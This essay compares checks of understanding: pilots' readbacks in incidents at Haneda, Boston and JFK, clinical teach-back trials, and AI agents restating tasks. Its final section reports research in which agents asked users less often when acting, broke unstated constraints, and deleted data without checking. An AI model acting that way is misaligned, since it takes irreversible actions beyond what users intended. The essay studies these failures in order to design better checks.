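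A heading of 050 is roughly north-east and 200 is a little west of south, so the pilot was wrong by 150 degrees. The pilot read the wrong heading back to the one person who knew the right one, who could have caught the mistake by comparing the two. At Haneda, by contrast, the Dash 8's readback contained nothing that the controller could have caught.

Other reports suggest why this comparison can fail. One controller cleared an aircraft to flight level 240, "thinking all the time I had said FL280". This controller was presumably listening for 280, and so could have missed the 240 in the readback, just as expectation can keep a controller from hearing a pilot's wrong digit. Another gave an aircraft an altitude of 14,000 feet that was meant for a different flight, then typed the wrong altitude into the aircraft's data block, the label beside it on the radar display, so checking the readback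 against the label would have confirmed the mistake. A third meant to send one aircraft to 5,000 feet but told a different one to descend to 4,000.

Seventy-three of the incident reports described a Type II error, and most gave no reason for it. The commonest reason was controller workload, in 11% of them, or about eight reports. The consequences look like this beside those of wrong readbacks that controllers did not correct:

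| Consequence named in the report | Uncorrected wrong readback | Type II hearback error |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude deviation | 49% | 30% |
| Loss of required separation | 35% | 32% |
| Operational error (a loss of separation caused by air traffic control) | 23% | 22% |

A report can name more than one consequence, so the rows overlap. Altitude deviations are probably less common after Type II errors because the crew flies to the altitude the controller assigned, and Cardosi and colleagues define a deviation as a departure from the assigned altitude. Aircraft lost separation about equally often in the two groups, so among reported incidents, following a wrong clearance seems to be about as dangerous as accidentally departing from a correct one.

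A pilot can sometimes notice that a heading is wrong. A crew that expects to leave towards the north-east, for example, can question a heading of 200. But controllers often turn aircraft away from their destination to keep them clear of other traffic, so an odd heading is weak evidence of a mistake. Unless the controller has explained the purpose of the turn, the pilot has little to check the heading against.

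### Taking off from "line up and wait"

A crew can also read back a correct instruction and then do something else. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two such incidents in the United States in early 2023. They look similar from the tower, but the pilots made different mistakes.

On the evening of 27 February, a Hop-A-Jet Learjet 60 was leaving Boston for Fort Lauderdale. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the tower told its crew to line up and wait on runway 09. A JetBlue airliner had clearance to land on runway 04R, which crosses runway 09. The Learjet crew read back the instruction, then began their take-off.

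An alarm from the airport's surface surveillance system alerted the controller, who told the JetBlue crew to abandon the landing when they were already over their runway. At the closest point, the airliner was about 30 feet above the ground, near where the runways cross.

The Learjet's captain told investigators that the crew had heard what seemed to be a "Line Up and Wait" clearance. He said he had probably responded to it, "but in his mind, they were cleared for takeoff". The crew flew on towards Florida and learned that something was wrong only when air traffic control sent them a telephone number to call after landing. The captain had more than 22,500 hours of flying experience, so unfamiliarity with the phrase probably doesn't explain the mistake.

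The NTSB found a problem of understanding by the flight crew. That fits the captain's account and the crew's apparent ignorance of any error, but the evidence is thin. The board's report omits the exact words of the readback, and the NTSB lists Boston among the investigations that suffered because the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the relevant audio. We can't tell whether the captain misunderstood the instruction when he heard it, or briefly understood it and then slipped into the routine of taking off. "Line up and wait" and "cleared for take-off" both send an aircraft onto the runway, and they differ only in whether it may then take off.

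### The missed turn at JFK

Six weeks earlier, on 13 January, an American Airlines Boeing 777 crossed the wrong runway at New York's John F. Kennedy airport (JFK). The NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Rejected Takeoff* (2024) quotes the readbacks word for word. The ground controller first told the crew to taxi towards runway 4L along taxiway B and stop short of taxiway K. The first officer answered, "Bravo short of Kilo American one zero six." The controller later told them to cross runway 31L at K, and the first officer read back, "Cross three one left at kilo for American one oh six heavy."

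Both readbacks were correct. The crew needed to turn right onto taxiway K and cross runway 31L, but the captain continued along B, took the next right, onto J, and crossed runway 4L while a Delta Boeing 737 was taking off on it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:40:13 | Controller clears the 777 to cross runway 31L at taxiway K |
| 20:43:06 | The 777 receives its final loading figures |
| 20:44:15 | The 777 passes K without turning; at about this time the tower clears the Delta for take-off |
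| 20:44:30 | The 777 turns onto J; the Delta starts its take-off roll |
| 20:44:42 | Surface surveillance alarm sounds in the tower |
| 20:44:47 | Controller cancels the Delta's take-off clearance |
| 20:44:50 | The 777's nose enters runway 4L |

The Delta reached about 105 knots before it slowed, about 2,300 feet from the crossing. Nobody was hurt.

The captain told investigators that he believed he had heard and understood the clearance, and his briefing to the other two pilots on the new route also suggests that he had. After the departure runway changed from 31L to 4L, he told them, by his account, that the controller would bring them up to K and then tell them when to cross. He had explained the route correctly in his own words before he went the wrong way. Even if the controller had asked for a teach-back at 20:40, the captain would probably have passed.

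The NTSB concluded that he forgot the turn. Remembering to do something later, which psychologists call prospective memory, tends to fail when other tasks fill the delay. This delay lasted four minutes. The crew had begun to taxi without the final loading figures, which usually arrive soon after an aircraft leaves the gate, and they also had to deal with several turbulence warnings. When the figures came, the captain and first officer began checking their take-off calculations, which they were discussing as the aircraft approached K.

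The captain then followed a familiar route out of habit. An experienced pilot can follow a taxiway with little conscious attention, except where two routes divide. The usual routes to 4L and 31L divide at K. Past K, the aircraft faced taxiway J and the flashing lights at runway 4L, and from there the captain's usual route to 31L led across 4L. The NTSB calls this kind of slip environmental capture, in which familiar surroundings prompt a familiar action that the person did not intend.

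The crew had another chance to find the mistake. As they turned towards the runway, the captain said "cleared to cross", without saying which runway he meant. They were cleared to cross 31L but not 4L. He and the first officer looked both ways and called "clear left" and "clear right", but neither noticed the Delta. Signs with the runway's number were in the first officer's view for about ten seconds. She had just looked up from her calculations and knew the captain was familiar with the airport. The NTSB later recommended that crews say a runway's number before crossing it.

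Afterwards the captain asked the tower whether the last clearance had been to cross. On the telephone he said they had been told to cross "at Juliet and … or Kilo or something". By then he no longer reliably remembered the instruction his crew had read back correctly.

The two incidents call for different remedies. At Boston, if the captain's account is right, asking him what he was about to do would have exposed the error at once. At JFK, the same question four minutes before the turn would have produced the right answer. The NTSB suggests that the instruction to cross 31L could have reminded the captain to turn if the controller had given it closer to K.

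### Repeating words without working out what they mean

People can repeat a sentence without understanding it. The clearest evidence is transcortical sensory aphasia, a rare language disorder that can follow a stroke, in which patients understand little of what others say but can repeat whole sentences fluently. Healthy people do something similar when they repeat a phrase in a language they don't know.

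A pilot normally understands the words of an instruction but can read them back before working out all their consequences. The readback comes within seconds, while the sound of the instruction is still in short-term memory, so "Taxi to holding point C5" is easy to repeat. To act on it correctly, the pilot also has to realise that the aircraft must stop at C5, and that this rules out starting the checklist for entering the runway. Working that out takes attention, which a hurried crew may already be giving to the take-off.

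This may explain how the Haneda first officer could say one thing and do another, but none of the investigations has shown that it happened. It is also hard to test afterwards, because a person who repeated the words automatically may remember only the meaning they settled on, as the Haneda captain seems to have done.

Controllers and pilots use the same few standard phrases all day so that an unusual digit or a missing word will stand out. Such phrases probably also make it easier for a crew to give a fluent readback almost from habit. A controller might learn more about what the pilot was thinking from a hesitant or reworded reply, but it would be harder to check on a busy frequency.

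### Why the speaker thinks the message got through

Speakers also contribute to the problem. They know what they mean, so their own words tend to sound clearer to them than to anyone else. Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly measured this in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness* (2002). They gave speakers sentences with two possible meanings and told them which one to convey. The speaker said each sentence aloud to a listener, then judged which meaning the listener had understood.

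In Keysar and Henly's experiment, speakers tended to overestimate how often listeners had understood them. The effect may be smaller on the radio, because the experiment used deliberately ambiguous sentences, which air traffic control tries to avoid.

If the listeners had repeated each ambiguous sentence word for word, the speaker would probably have heard the intended meaning in it again. Similarly, a controller who knows that an Airbus is about to land may say "number one" to mean "number one after the Airbus", and hear that same meaning when the pilot reads it back.

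Something similar happens outside the laboratory. In *Interns Overestimate the Effectiveness of Their Hand-off Communication* (2010), Vivian Chang, Keysar and colleagues interviewed junior doctors in paediatrics after they had handed over patients to a colleague. The doctors handing over often believed they had communicated the most important piece of information about a patient when they had not. They got tasks across more often than general information about the patient.

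That last difference resembles what happened at Haneda. The first officer heard the task, taxiing to C5, well enough to repeat it. The controller didn't mention the background that would have explained it, which was a landing aircraft and a plan to use the gap behind it. A readback rule can make the pilot repeat everything the controller says, but it does nothing about what the controller leaves out because it seems obvious.

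### In defence of readback

Readback is still useful despite these cases. Its main purpose is to catch mishearing, and on the US tapes from the 1990s it gave controllers the chance to correct about two thirds of wrong readbacks. Most of those errors will never be written up.

In one incident report that Cardosi and colleagues analysed, a copilot who did not believe in complete readbacks because they "clutter the frequency" answered "Roger" to a clearance to enter a runway and hold there. The clearance was for another aircraft, and an incoming flight had to abandon its landing. In 29% of the errors with no readback, pilots heard what they expected and then did something other than what the controller had told them. A readback would have given the controller a chance to catch at least some of these errors.

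A readback can also help a crew that is confidently wrong. One crew expected to land on runway 18R, but the controller apparently cleared them for 18L. All of them wore headsets and heard 18R. The captain read back "Cleared for 18R", and the tower then cleared them to land there. Cardosi and colleagues say that the readback saved them from an unauthorised landing. The pilot's account does not show that the tower acted because of the readback, but the captain had at least said on the radio which runway the crew believed they were cleared for before they landed.

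Accidents also give a distorted picture, because a successful check removes its own cases from the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews misunderstand 1,000 instructions. In 900 of these the readback contains the wrong words, and in the other 100 it is correct. The share of remaining misunderstandings with a correct readback then depends on how well controllers catch the wrong ones:

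| Wrong readbacks corrected | Misunderstandings that remain | Share of these with a correct readback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% |
| 66% | 406 | 25% |
| 90% | 190 | 53% |
| 99% | 109 | 92% |

The number of misunderstandings with a correct readback is 100 in every row. Their share rises because controllers catch more of the incorrect readbacks. If controllers became almost perfect at hearback, nearly every misunderstanding that led to an accident would involve a correct readback, and readback would look useless to anyone who studied only accidents.

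A correct readback may reassure the controller too much. At JFK, the ground controller saw the 777 swing left on taxiway B and took this for the start of a wide right turn onto K. He then dealt with another aircraft and a vehicle. He told investigators he expected the crew to follow the route because they had read it back correctly. If controllers watch less closely after a correct readback, they lose some of the protection gained by catching misheard words.

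Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and it is probably smaller than the benefit of readback. A ground controller with several aircraft moving at once has to look away from each of them at some point, and a correct readback is a better reason to do so than "Roger". But it is only evidence that the crew heard the words, and the controller at JFK took it as evidence of more than that. In both American incidents, the tower stopped the other aircraft in time because of an alarm that responds to the positions of aircraft and does not depend on what their crews say.

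## Choosing a stronger check than repetition

A doctor told a patient with diabetes to add metformin, twice a day, to the glipizide he was already taking. Three months later his blood sugar was still too high. He had taken the metformin but thought the doctor wanted him to stop the glipizide. The doctor, one of the experts interviewed in *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, thinks teach-back could have helped.

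If the patient had repeated "add metformin twice a day" word for word, the doctor would have heard nothing wrong. A stronger check requires an answer that would be different if the receiver had misunderstood. Even a paraphrase might have failed, since "I take the new one, metformin, morning and evening" is true whether or not the patient also takes glipizide. "Tell me every pill you'll take tomorrow" would probably have worked, because the glipizide would have been missing from the answer.

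Asking "Does that make sense?" is no better than asking for a repetition, because people who have misunderstood often don't know it. The man with the metformin, for example, would presumably have said yes. In *Does that make sense?*, a talk for clinicians, Coleman (2026) warns that relying on patients' own reports of understanding undermines safety.

### What to ask for

A paraphrase exposes a misunderstanding, such as a heading taken for a flight level. It takes a few seconds, and the sender has to compare meanings, which is harder to do alongside another task than matching words. A receiver can pass the check by swapping in synonyms and leaving the doubtful part as vague as before. "We'll head over to C5" paraphrases the instruction at Haneda, but the controller still wouldn't have known whether the crew meant to stop there.

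In teach-back, the sender asks the receiver to explain the whole message in their own words, corrects whatever is wrong or missing, and asks again. AHRQ's *Guide to Improving Patient Safety in Primary Care Settings* calls it "more than repeating what they heard". It finds gaps well, because anything the receiver never took in will be missing from the explanation. It usually takes a minute or more and can be awkward. The doctor in the metformin case worries about sounding condescending, and *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice* found that hospital staff could feel insecure when the method seemed unnatural to them. It helps if clinicians present it as a test of how clearly they explained things. A patient with a good memory can still pass by reciting the doctor's phrases, and a hurried clinician may supply part of the answer.

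The receiver can also state the next action and its limits, as in "taxi to C5 and stop there, short of the runway". This catches a receiver who knows the words but draws the wrong conclusion from them, as the Boston captain may have done with "line up and wait". Each transmission takes slightly longer, which adds up on a busy frequency. The statement also has to cover the point on which the two people's understandings differ. The Haneda crew could have truthfully announced that they were turning towards C5 without revealing the misunderstanding. Stating the next action also doesn't prevent the kind of forgetting that led to the missed turn at JFK. An AI agent provides this kind of check when it presents its plan before starting work.

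A "what would you do if" question checks whether someone has understood the parts of a message that don't call for immediate action, such as warnings and conditions. A nurse might ask a patient going home after a head injury, "What would you do if your headache got worse on Thursday?" The question is quick to ask, but the nurse has to think of a case that a patient who hadn't understood would get wrong. Asking what to do if someone collapsed would be a poor check, because nearly everyone would call an ambulance whether or not they had listened to the advice.

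Watching the receiver do the first step shows whether they can do the task, not just describe it. Clinicians call this show-back when they ask a patient to demonstrate a skill. In an example from AHRQ, a home nurse shows a patient and a family caregiver how to change a dressing, and watching them do it would reveal mistakes they might never mention. *Analysis of a Medication Safety Intervention in the Pediatric Emergency Department* cites a study in which 32% of parents got a dose of acetaminophen wrong immediately after discharge, even though they had a dosing sheet.

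Watching the receiver's first step takes up the sender's time, and it is safe only if that step is harmless or easy to stop. People may also take more care while someone is watching. The first step can also look the same whether the receiver has understood the instruction or misunderstood it, as the 777's left turn did at JFK.

### Reading the runway sign aloud

The JFK captain needed a check at the runway itself, long after the readback. In November 2026 the FAA recommended one in a notice to operators, InFO 26016. It wants airlines, charter companies and operators of shared-ownership aircraft to require crews to announce any runway they are about to cross, using the designation on the airport signs (Aviation International News, *FAA Recommends Runway Crossing Callouts for Part 135 and 91K Operators*, 2026). The idea comes from the NTSB's investigation of the JFK crossing.

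If the captain had added a runway number from memory to his "cleared to cross", he would probably have said "31 left", the runway he had clearance to cross, which would have sounded right to everyone. If he had read the number from the sign instead, he would have said "4 left". The other two pilots told the NTSB that they remembered the clearance throughout the taxi, so hearing "4 left" could have alerted them.

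With this announcement, the crew checks their intention against their surroundings just before they act. It takes about two seconds and no radio time, but it can only reveal that a crew is at the wrong runway. At Haneda and Naha, the crews were at the runway they expected but lacked permission to enter it, so reading its number aloud would have confirmed what they already believed.

Crews could also start making the announcement out of habit. The NTSB thinks the JFK pilots may have called "clear left" and "clear right" by rote, and a pilot who expects 31L might say it without looking at the sign. The FAA exempts operators that have installed a system that announces the runway aloud, or equivalent technology. Such a system's output doesn't depend on which runway the pilot expects.

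An older FAA circular already advised crews to say the runway's number as they approached its holding line, but American Airlines' procedures didn't require it. The new notice is also only a recommendation, so its effect depends on what companies write into their procedures. The FAA separately asked operators to address navigation errors caused by multitasking on the ground, a problem closer to the cause of the captain's mistake.

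### What the teach-back trials found

Research on the stronger checks has mostly examined teach-back, and most of it looks favourable. *Teach-back* (2020), a systematic review, reports that the method was effective in 95% of studies. However, most of the studies that measured learning tested people immediately after the session, when they had had little time to forget.

A study in a Dutch emergency department shows how much timing matters. For *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (2020), Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues first questioned 239 patients after an ordinary discharge talk. With the next 244 patients, a nurse added a teach-back covering the diagnosis, treatment, follow-up and reasons to return, and a researcher then asked about the same four topics.

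Immediately after discharge, 49% of the first group and 12% of the teach-back group had a gap in their understanding of at least one topic. Two to four days later, by telephone, the figures were 53% and 34%, so the difference had halved. The first interview overstates the benefit of teach-back because those patients had just practised answering much the same questions. The telephone call is a fairer test, though the researchers did not randomise the patients, and more of the first group came at busy hours.

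The teach-back took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds, on top of a discharge talk of just over three minutes. It could not fully make up for what the talk left out. Doctors told only 63% of patients which symptoms should prompt them to return, so the rest had no such warning to teach back.

Randomised trials give better evidence, and some measured what people did as well as what they remembered. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine trials with 1,299 participants. Three of these were about liquid medicines for children: Yin and colleagues (2008), Li and colleagues (2020), and *Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children* (Carroll, Johnson and colleagues, 2024).

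| Outcome | With teach-back | Usual counselling | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: named a safe dose 2–3 days later | 71% | 45% | Li and colleagues |
| Recall: named the prescribed dose 2–3 days later | 93% | 80% | Carroll and colleagues |
| Behaviour: measured out a wrong dose at home | 30% | 54% | Carroll and colleagues |
| Behaviour: daily medicine, dose wrong by more than 20% | 5% | 48% | Yin and colleagues |
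| Behaviour: did not take the daily medicine as prescribed | 9% | 38% | Yin and colleagues |

Li's recall result is uncertain because the researchers reached only 35 of the 66 people in the teach-back group, compared with 62 of 83 in the other group. If everyone they missed had named a wrong dose, 38% of the teach-back group and 34% of the other group would have named the right one.

The results on dosing are more convincing. Carroll's team asked caregivers to photograph the filled syringe at home, and two staff members read the dose without knowing which group the caregiver was in. In the teach-back group, 5 of 76 caregivers misstated the dose, but 24 of 79 drew up a wrong amount, so most of those dosing errors probably came from people who could have passed a spoken check. The errors were usually small. Only two caregivers in the teach-back group were off by more than 10%, compared with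 nine of 72 in the other group. The extra counselling took about five minutes.

Şenol and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for dosing and low for knowledge. But none of the three trials tested teach-back on its own. The parents also got simplified instructions, often with pictures, and Yin's and Carroll's teams demonstrated how to measure the dose. Watching someone fill the syringe could account for much of the improvement.

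Chen and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing teach-back alone. They used visual aids to show 85 caregivers how much fluoride toothpaste a child needs, and added teach-back for about half of them. The teach-back group got nearer to the right amount, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.40). This is only weak evidence against using teach-back for a complicated treatment, because an amount of toothpaste is easy to understand once someone has seen it.

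Results for adults are less clear. A 2026 meta-analysis described by Şenol and colleagues found no consistent effect on knowledge, but some improvement in confidence and in following health advice, with low or very low certainty. In *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management*, a small study of stroke patients, those who received teach-back felt they understood their medicines better a week later, but they did not know significantly more about their new medicines or take them more reliably. It is worrying that they felt more confident without knowing more, because teach-back is meant to expose misunderstandings.

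Hospital readmissions depend less directly on what a patient can explain at the bedside. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart-failure programme in which 30-day readmissions fell from 27% to 10%, but teach-back was only one part of the programme. In another study the paper cites, patients who answered teach-back questions correctly in hospital were not significantly less likely to be readmitted.

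Staff also have to carry out the check. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that trainee doctors in a 2019 study thought they used teach-back 60% of the time but used it only 2.5%. After training, the figure rose to 53%. A hospital that relied on doctors' own accounts would greatly overestimate how often it checks patients' understanding.

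No trial seems to have directly compared verbatim repetition with paraphrase. A good trial would use messages that contain both an ambiguous instruction and an exact number, because paraphrase should work better for the instruction and worse for the number.

### Numbers still need repeating

A pilot who answers "heading 050" with "turning north-east" has understood the instruction, but the controller can't tell whether the aircraft will fly 050 or 040. A parent who turns 2.5 ml into "half a teaspoon" has done the arithmetic correctly but may measure the dose at home with a kitchen spoon. Some values, such as a radio frequency or a transponder code, have no meaning to paraphrase.

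The receiver should therefore repeat numbers, units and names exactly, and restate the purpose and limits in their own words. It makes sense to say the numbers first, before they fade from memory. A longer reply also gives the sender more to check, and the sender can miss a wrong digit when the rest sounds sensible.

### One order and three replies

Suppose a doctor treating a man with a broken hip says, "Give two milligrams of morphine IV every five minutes." The doctor wants to make the pain bearable, and wants the nurse to stop if the patient becomes drowsy, but hasn't said either. The nurse could reply in three ways:

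- "Okay."
- "Two milligrams of morphine IV every five minutes."
- "Two milligrams of morphine IV every five minutes until the pain is bearable. I'll stop if he gets drowsy, and check with you at ten milligrams."

| Can the doctor rule this out? | "Okay" | Verbatim check-back | With purpose and stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody heard the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The nurse heard another drug, dose or interval | No | Yes | Yes |
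| The nurse plans to continue until the pain has gone | No | No | Yes |
| The nurse has no limit in mind | No | No | Yes |
| The syringe contains the wrong amount | No | No | No |

The "yes" entries assume that the doctor listens and that the nurse means what he or she says. The longest reply takes about seven seconds more than the verbatim check-back, but the doctor learns about a limit that the order left out. If the patient is frail and the doctor would rather pause at six milligrams, the doctor can say so then. A nurse could still recite a standard stopping rule without thinking about this patient.

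None of the replies shows what is in the syringe. Morphine often comes at 10 mg per ml, and staff commonly dilute it to 1 mg per ml before giving small doses. If a nurse forgot to dilute it and injected 2 ml, the patient would get 20 mg instead of 2 mg. To catch this mistake, someone has to look at the ampoule and the syringe before the first injection.

### Matching the check to the hazard

A check is worth more time when a mistake would be more harmful and permanent. If an action can't be undone, the sender can sometimes split the order, for example by asking the nurse to draw up the drug and show the syringe before giving it. The sender may save time on an easily reversed action by letting the receiver start and watching what happens. In an emergency, there may be time only for an exact repetition and one stated limit.

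| Hazard | Time available | Can the action be undone? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, unit or name | Seconds | Either | Verbatim repetition |
| Words with two meanings | Seconds | Usually, if someone notices soon | Paraphrase, with exact values repeated |
| Receiver goes too far or fails to stop | Seconds | Often not | Next action and its limit |
| Long or unfamiliar instructions | Minutes | Partly | Teach-back, with a written copy |
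| Warning sign that may appear later | Minutes | Often not | "What would you do if" question |
| Poor technique | Minutes | Yes, at the first step | Watch the first step |
| Poor technique | Minutes | No | Watch a rehearsal |
| Right instruction, wrong place | Seconds before acting | Often not | Read the sign or label aloud and compare it with the instruction |

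## What an AI agent's restatement of a task shows

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. Suppose a user types "Delete the old reports from the shared folder" to an agent that can list, open and delete files. Before deleting anything, the agent could reply in any of these ways:

- with an acknowledgement, such as "Understood, deleting them now";
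- with a restatement, which is its account of the task: "You want me to delete reports more than a year old from the finance team's folder";
- with a clarifying question: "Do you mean the finance team's folder or the sales team's?";
- with a plan: "I'll list the files in the finance folder, select the reports last modified more than a year ago, and delete them."

An agent's acknowledgement, like "Roger", gives the user nothing to correct. A restatement, question or plan can be part of a confirmation, in which the agent presents a task, plan or action and a person approves or corrects it. One reply can serve several of these purposes. For example, the plan above also shows how the agent has interpreted "old".

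A clarifying question can ask for a fact or for permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates the two in 156 short scenarios that test when an agent should check with its user. An agent asks for a fact when it needs to know which of two files called final_report.pdf the user means, and for permission when it wants to permanently delete a file. A plain "yes" settled the matter 97.5% of the time after a simple request for permission, but was far less reliable after questions that mixed the two. For example, a user who answers "yes" to "Shall I delete the report, and which version?" hasn't chosen a version.

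### How a model generates a restatement

A language model generates each piece of text from what is already in its context: the user's messages, the files it has opened, the results of its tool calls and its own earlier output. To restate a task, the model generates a new description from that context. It then generates its actions from a context that includes the description.

A restatement can therefore copy an ambiguity without resolving it. "I'll delete the old reports" is a natural continuation of "Delete the old reports", and the model can generate it even if nothing in the context determines what "old" means. The agent has to choose a cut-off only when it puts file names into a delete command, and it may not mention the choice. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, has a similar example. "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archiving messages, deleting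 them or unsubscribing from mailing lists, and "Sure, I'll clean up your Gmail" doesn't show which of these the agent will do.

But a restatement can also affect what the agent does next. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models became more likely to make a tool call after seeing the same call fail, because the text of the failed call was still in the context. A second failure increased the effect by a factor of about 28. Telling the models not to repeat a failed call made no measurable difference. The size of this effect doesn't apply here, because larger models are probably less prone to copying themselves and a restatement isn't a failed command. Still, the words "more than a year old" in the restatement probably influenced the delete command that followed.

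No published study seems to have directly tested whether an agent carries out a task better after restating it. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) comes closest, testing whether models do better when given the same prompt twice. Models that answered without reasoning first did clearly better in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark, and clearly worse in none. On one task, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21% to 97%. Repetition probably helps partly because models process text in order. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes them before it reaches the question, and the second copy lets it process them again afterward.

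An agent that restates a long request might benefit in the same way. But an exact repetition adds no information about what the user meant, and the result may not hold for agents that reason before they act. To test this directly, researchers could give agents the same ambiguous tasks with no restatement, with a restatement that nobody answers, and with a restatement that the user can correct. Comparing the last two conditions would show how much of any benefit comes from the user.

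### Compared with a pilot's readback

A controller and a user want to know the same five things, but a readback and a restatement provide different evidence about them:

| What the sender wants to know | Pilot's verbatim readback | Agent's restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the words arrive? | Yes, for the words repeated | Seldom in doubt, because typed text arrives intact |
| Has the receiver retained them? | For a few seconds | They stay in the context, at least for a while |
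| Did the receiver take them in the intended sense? | Only if the wording shows it | Only if it is more specific than the request |
| Were they the words the sender meant? | The controller may notice a slip | The user may notice a slip |
| Will the right action follow? | Not shown | Not shown, but the restatement can influence it |

An agent that repeats a typed request word for word gives the user even less information than a pilot's readback gives a controller, because there was little risk that the agent would receive the wrong words.

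The agent also doesn't forget a sentence after a few seconds, but it can lose an instruction during a long task. In their study of eight models, *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a typical arrangement in which the agent's own summary replaces the conversation once the conversation passes a set length. If the summary leaves out "except the audit reports", the agent may no longer have that exception when it deletes the files.

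A user who typed "finance" but meant "sales" can notice the mistake in a restatement, just as a controller can in a readback. But if the user hasn't decided what to ask for, there is no intention for a restatement to match. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives an invented example in which a manager asks a colleague to look into a client's account before Friday. The manager rejects the resulting risk analysis but can't say what would have been right. A list of specific files could at least help our user decide what counts as old.

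### Do models ask when something is unclear?

According to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Omar Shaikh and colleagues found in 2024 that language models did less than people to establish common ground and tended to presume it existed. Prompting the models to do more to establish it had some effect, but hardly brought their behaviour closer to people's.

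A later experiment shows what can happen when neither side checks. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. One partner could see a target pattern of four pieces and had to tell the other which of 24 pieces to use and where to put them. In half of the pairs, the partner giving instructions received snapshots of the other's progress.

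Pairs with the snapshots reproduced the pattern significantly more often. In earlier research, human pairs without a shared view had compensated by asking for more confirmation and clarification. The pairs with GPT-4.1 did the opposite. They asked fewer clarifying questions, made fewer corrections and more often simply accepted what was said. In one exchange, the person asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress, then moved on to the next piece. It could have asked the person to describe the board, which would have been a readback. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, so this is better evidence of how grounding can fail than of how often it fails now.

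People don't always ask about ambiguous instructions either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compared models with human players who followed building instructions in the video game Minecraft. The transcripts contained 16 phrases, such as "the red end", that could refer to more than one thing in the game, and the human builders asked about none of them. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five. Llama 2 13B asked about none, but about three when its prompt included an example of step-by-step reasoning.

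The models had a stronger reason to ask, because their instructions required a question whenever something might be unclear. The human builders often built something first and then asked "like that?" This works well when a player can remove a misplaced block, but an agent should ask before it permanently deletes 40 files.

How often a model asks also depends on whether it is judging an action or taking one. Pochampally first showed ten models a proposed action and asked how they would respond, then gave them the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when it had to act. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of this drop may be harmless, because the second test didn't show the models the proposed action and they could have chosen a safer one. But a user can't rely on an agent to ask before deleting files just because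 it says it should.

Agents seem more likely to stop when they don't know what to do than when they don't know what to avoid. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks with a missing or ambiguous goal, context or set of constraints. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions, partly because agents paused to ask for information. Unclear constraints mainly led agents to break them. A restatement should therefore include what the agent will not do, even if the user didn't mention any limits, because the agent may otherwise finish the task without asking about them.

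### Looking in the folder first

An agent can resolve some ambiguities by looking, without asking the user. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. The agent could correctly restate the task as "order the items on your checklist" and still order everything in the cart.

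ACCORD adds a check before any action that changes something. A second agent pauses the first, goes back over what it has already read, and looks up missing facts without changing anything. It then approves the action, or rejects it and shows the first agent the conflicting evidence. The researchers tested the method on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps:

| Hard AppWorld tasks | Tasks completed |
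|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary agent | 42.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, critiques its own proposed actions | 40.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to explore and to inspect rather than guess | 60.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, full ACCORD | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary agent | 73.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full ACCORD | 84.2% |

On these tasks, nearly all of GPT-5-mini's gain came from telling the agent to look, which is much cheaper than running a second agent. On the easier tasks, though, the second agent accounted for 6 of the 14 percentage points gained.

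Self-critique didn't help because the agent had no new facts. It often rejected actions because of wrong assumptions about the apps. Asking an agent "Are you sure you've understood?" is therefore probably less useful than asking it to open the relevant folder.

The timing of the check matters too. Telling GPT-5-mini only to survey the apps at the start lowered its score on the easier tasks from 63.7% to 61.9%. Of 30 failed AppWorld runs by the ordinary agent, 11 failed because the agent never obtained the information it needed, and 10 because it didn't use information it had. In one of the 11, a user wanted a payment card deleted from several apps, and the agent deleted it from one without checking the others. Listing files just before deleting them should help with both problems, since it requires a fresh look and provides the result just before the decision.

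### Three restatements of one request

Suppose the user with the shared folder wants to delete PDF reports about years before 2020. Colleagues still need the ones in the Audit subfolder. The agent could restate the request in three ways:

- Echo: "I'll delete the old reports from the shared folder."
- Paraphrase: "I'll clear out the reports in the shared folder that are more than a year old."
- Full restatement: "I found 60 PDF reports in Finance/Shared. I'd delete the 45 last modified more than a year ago, including 8 in the Audit subfolder, and keep the other 15. Both lists are below. I'd leave the spreadsheets alone. This folder has no trash, so nobody could restore the files."

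The table shows which mistakes an attentive user could catch from each:

| Possible mistake | Echo | Paraphrase | Full restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes "old" to mean over a year, not before 2020 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goes by the date last modified, not the year covered | No | No | Yes |
| Has chosen the wrong shared folder | No | No | Yes |
| Includes the audit reports | No | No | Yes |
| Deletes permanently when the user expects a trash folder | No | No | Yes |
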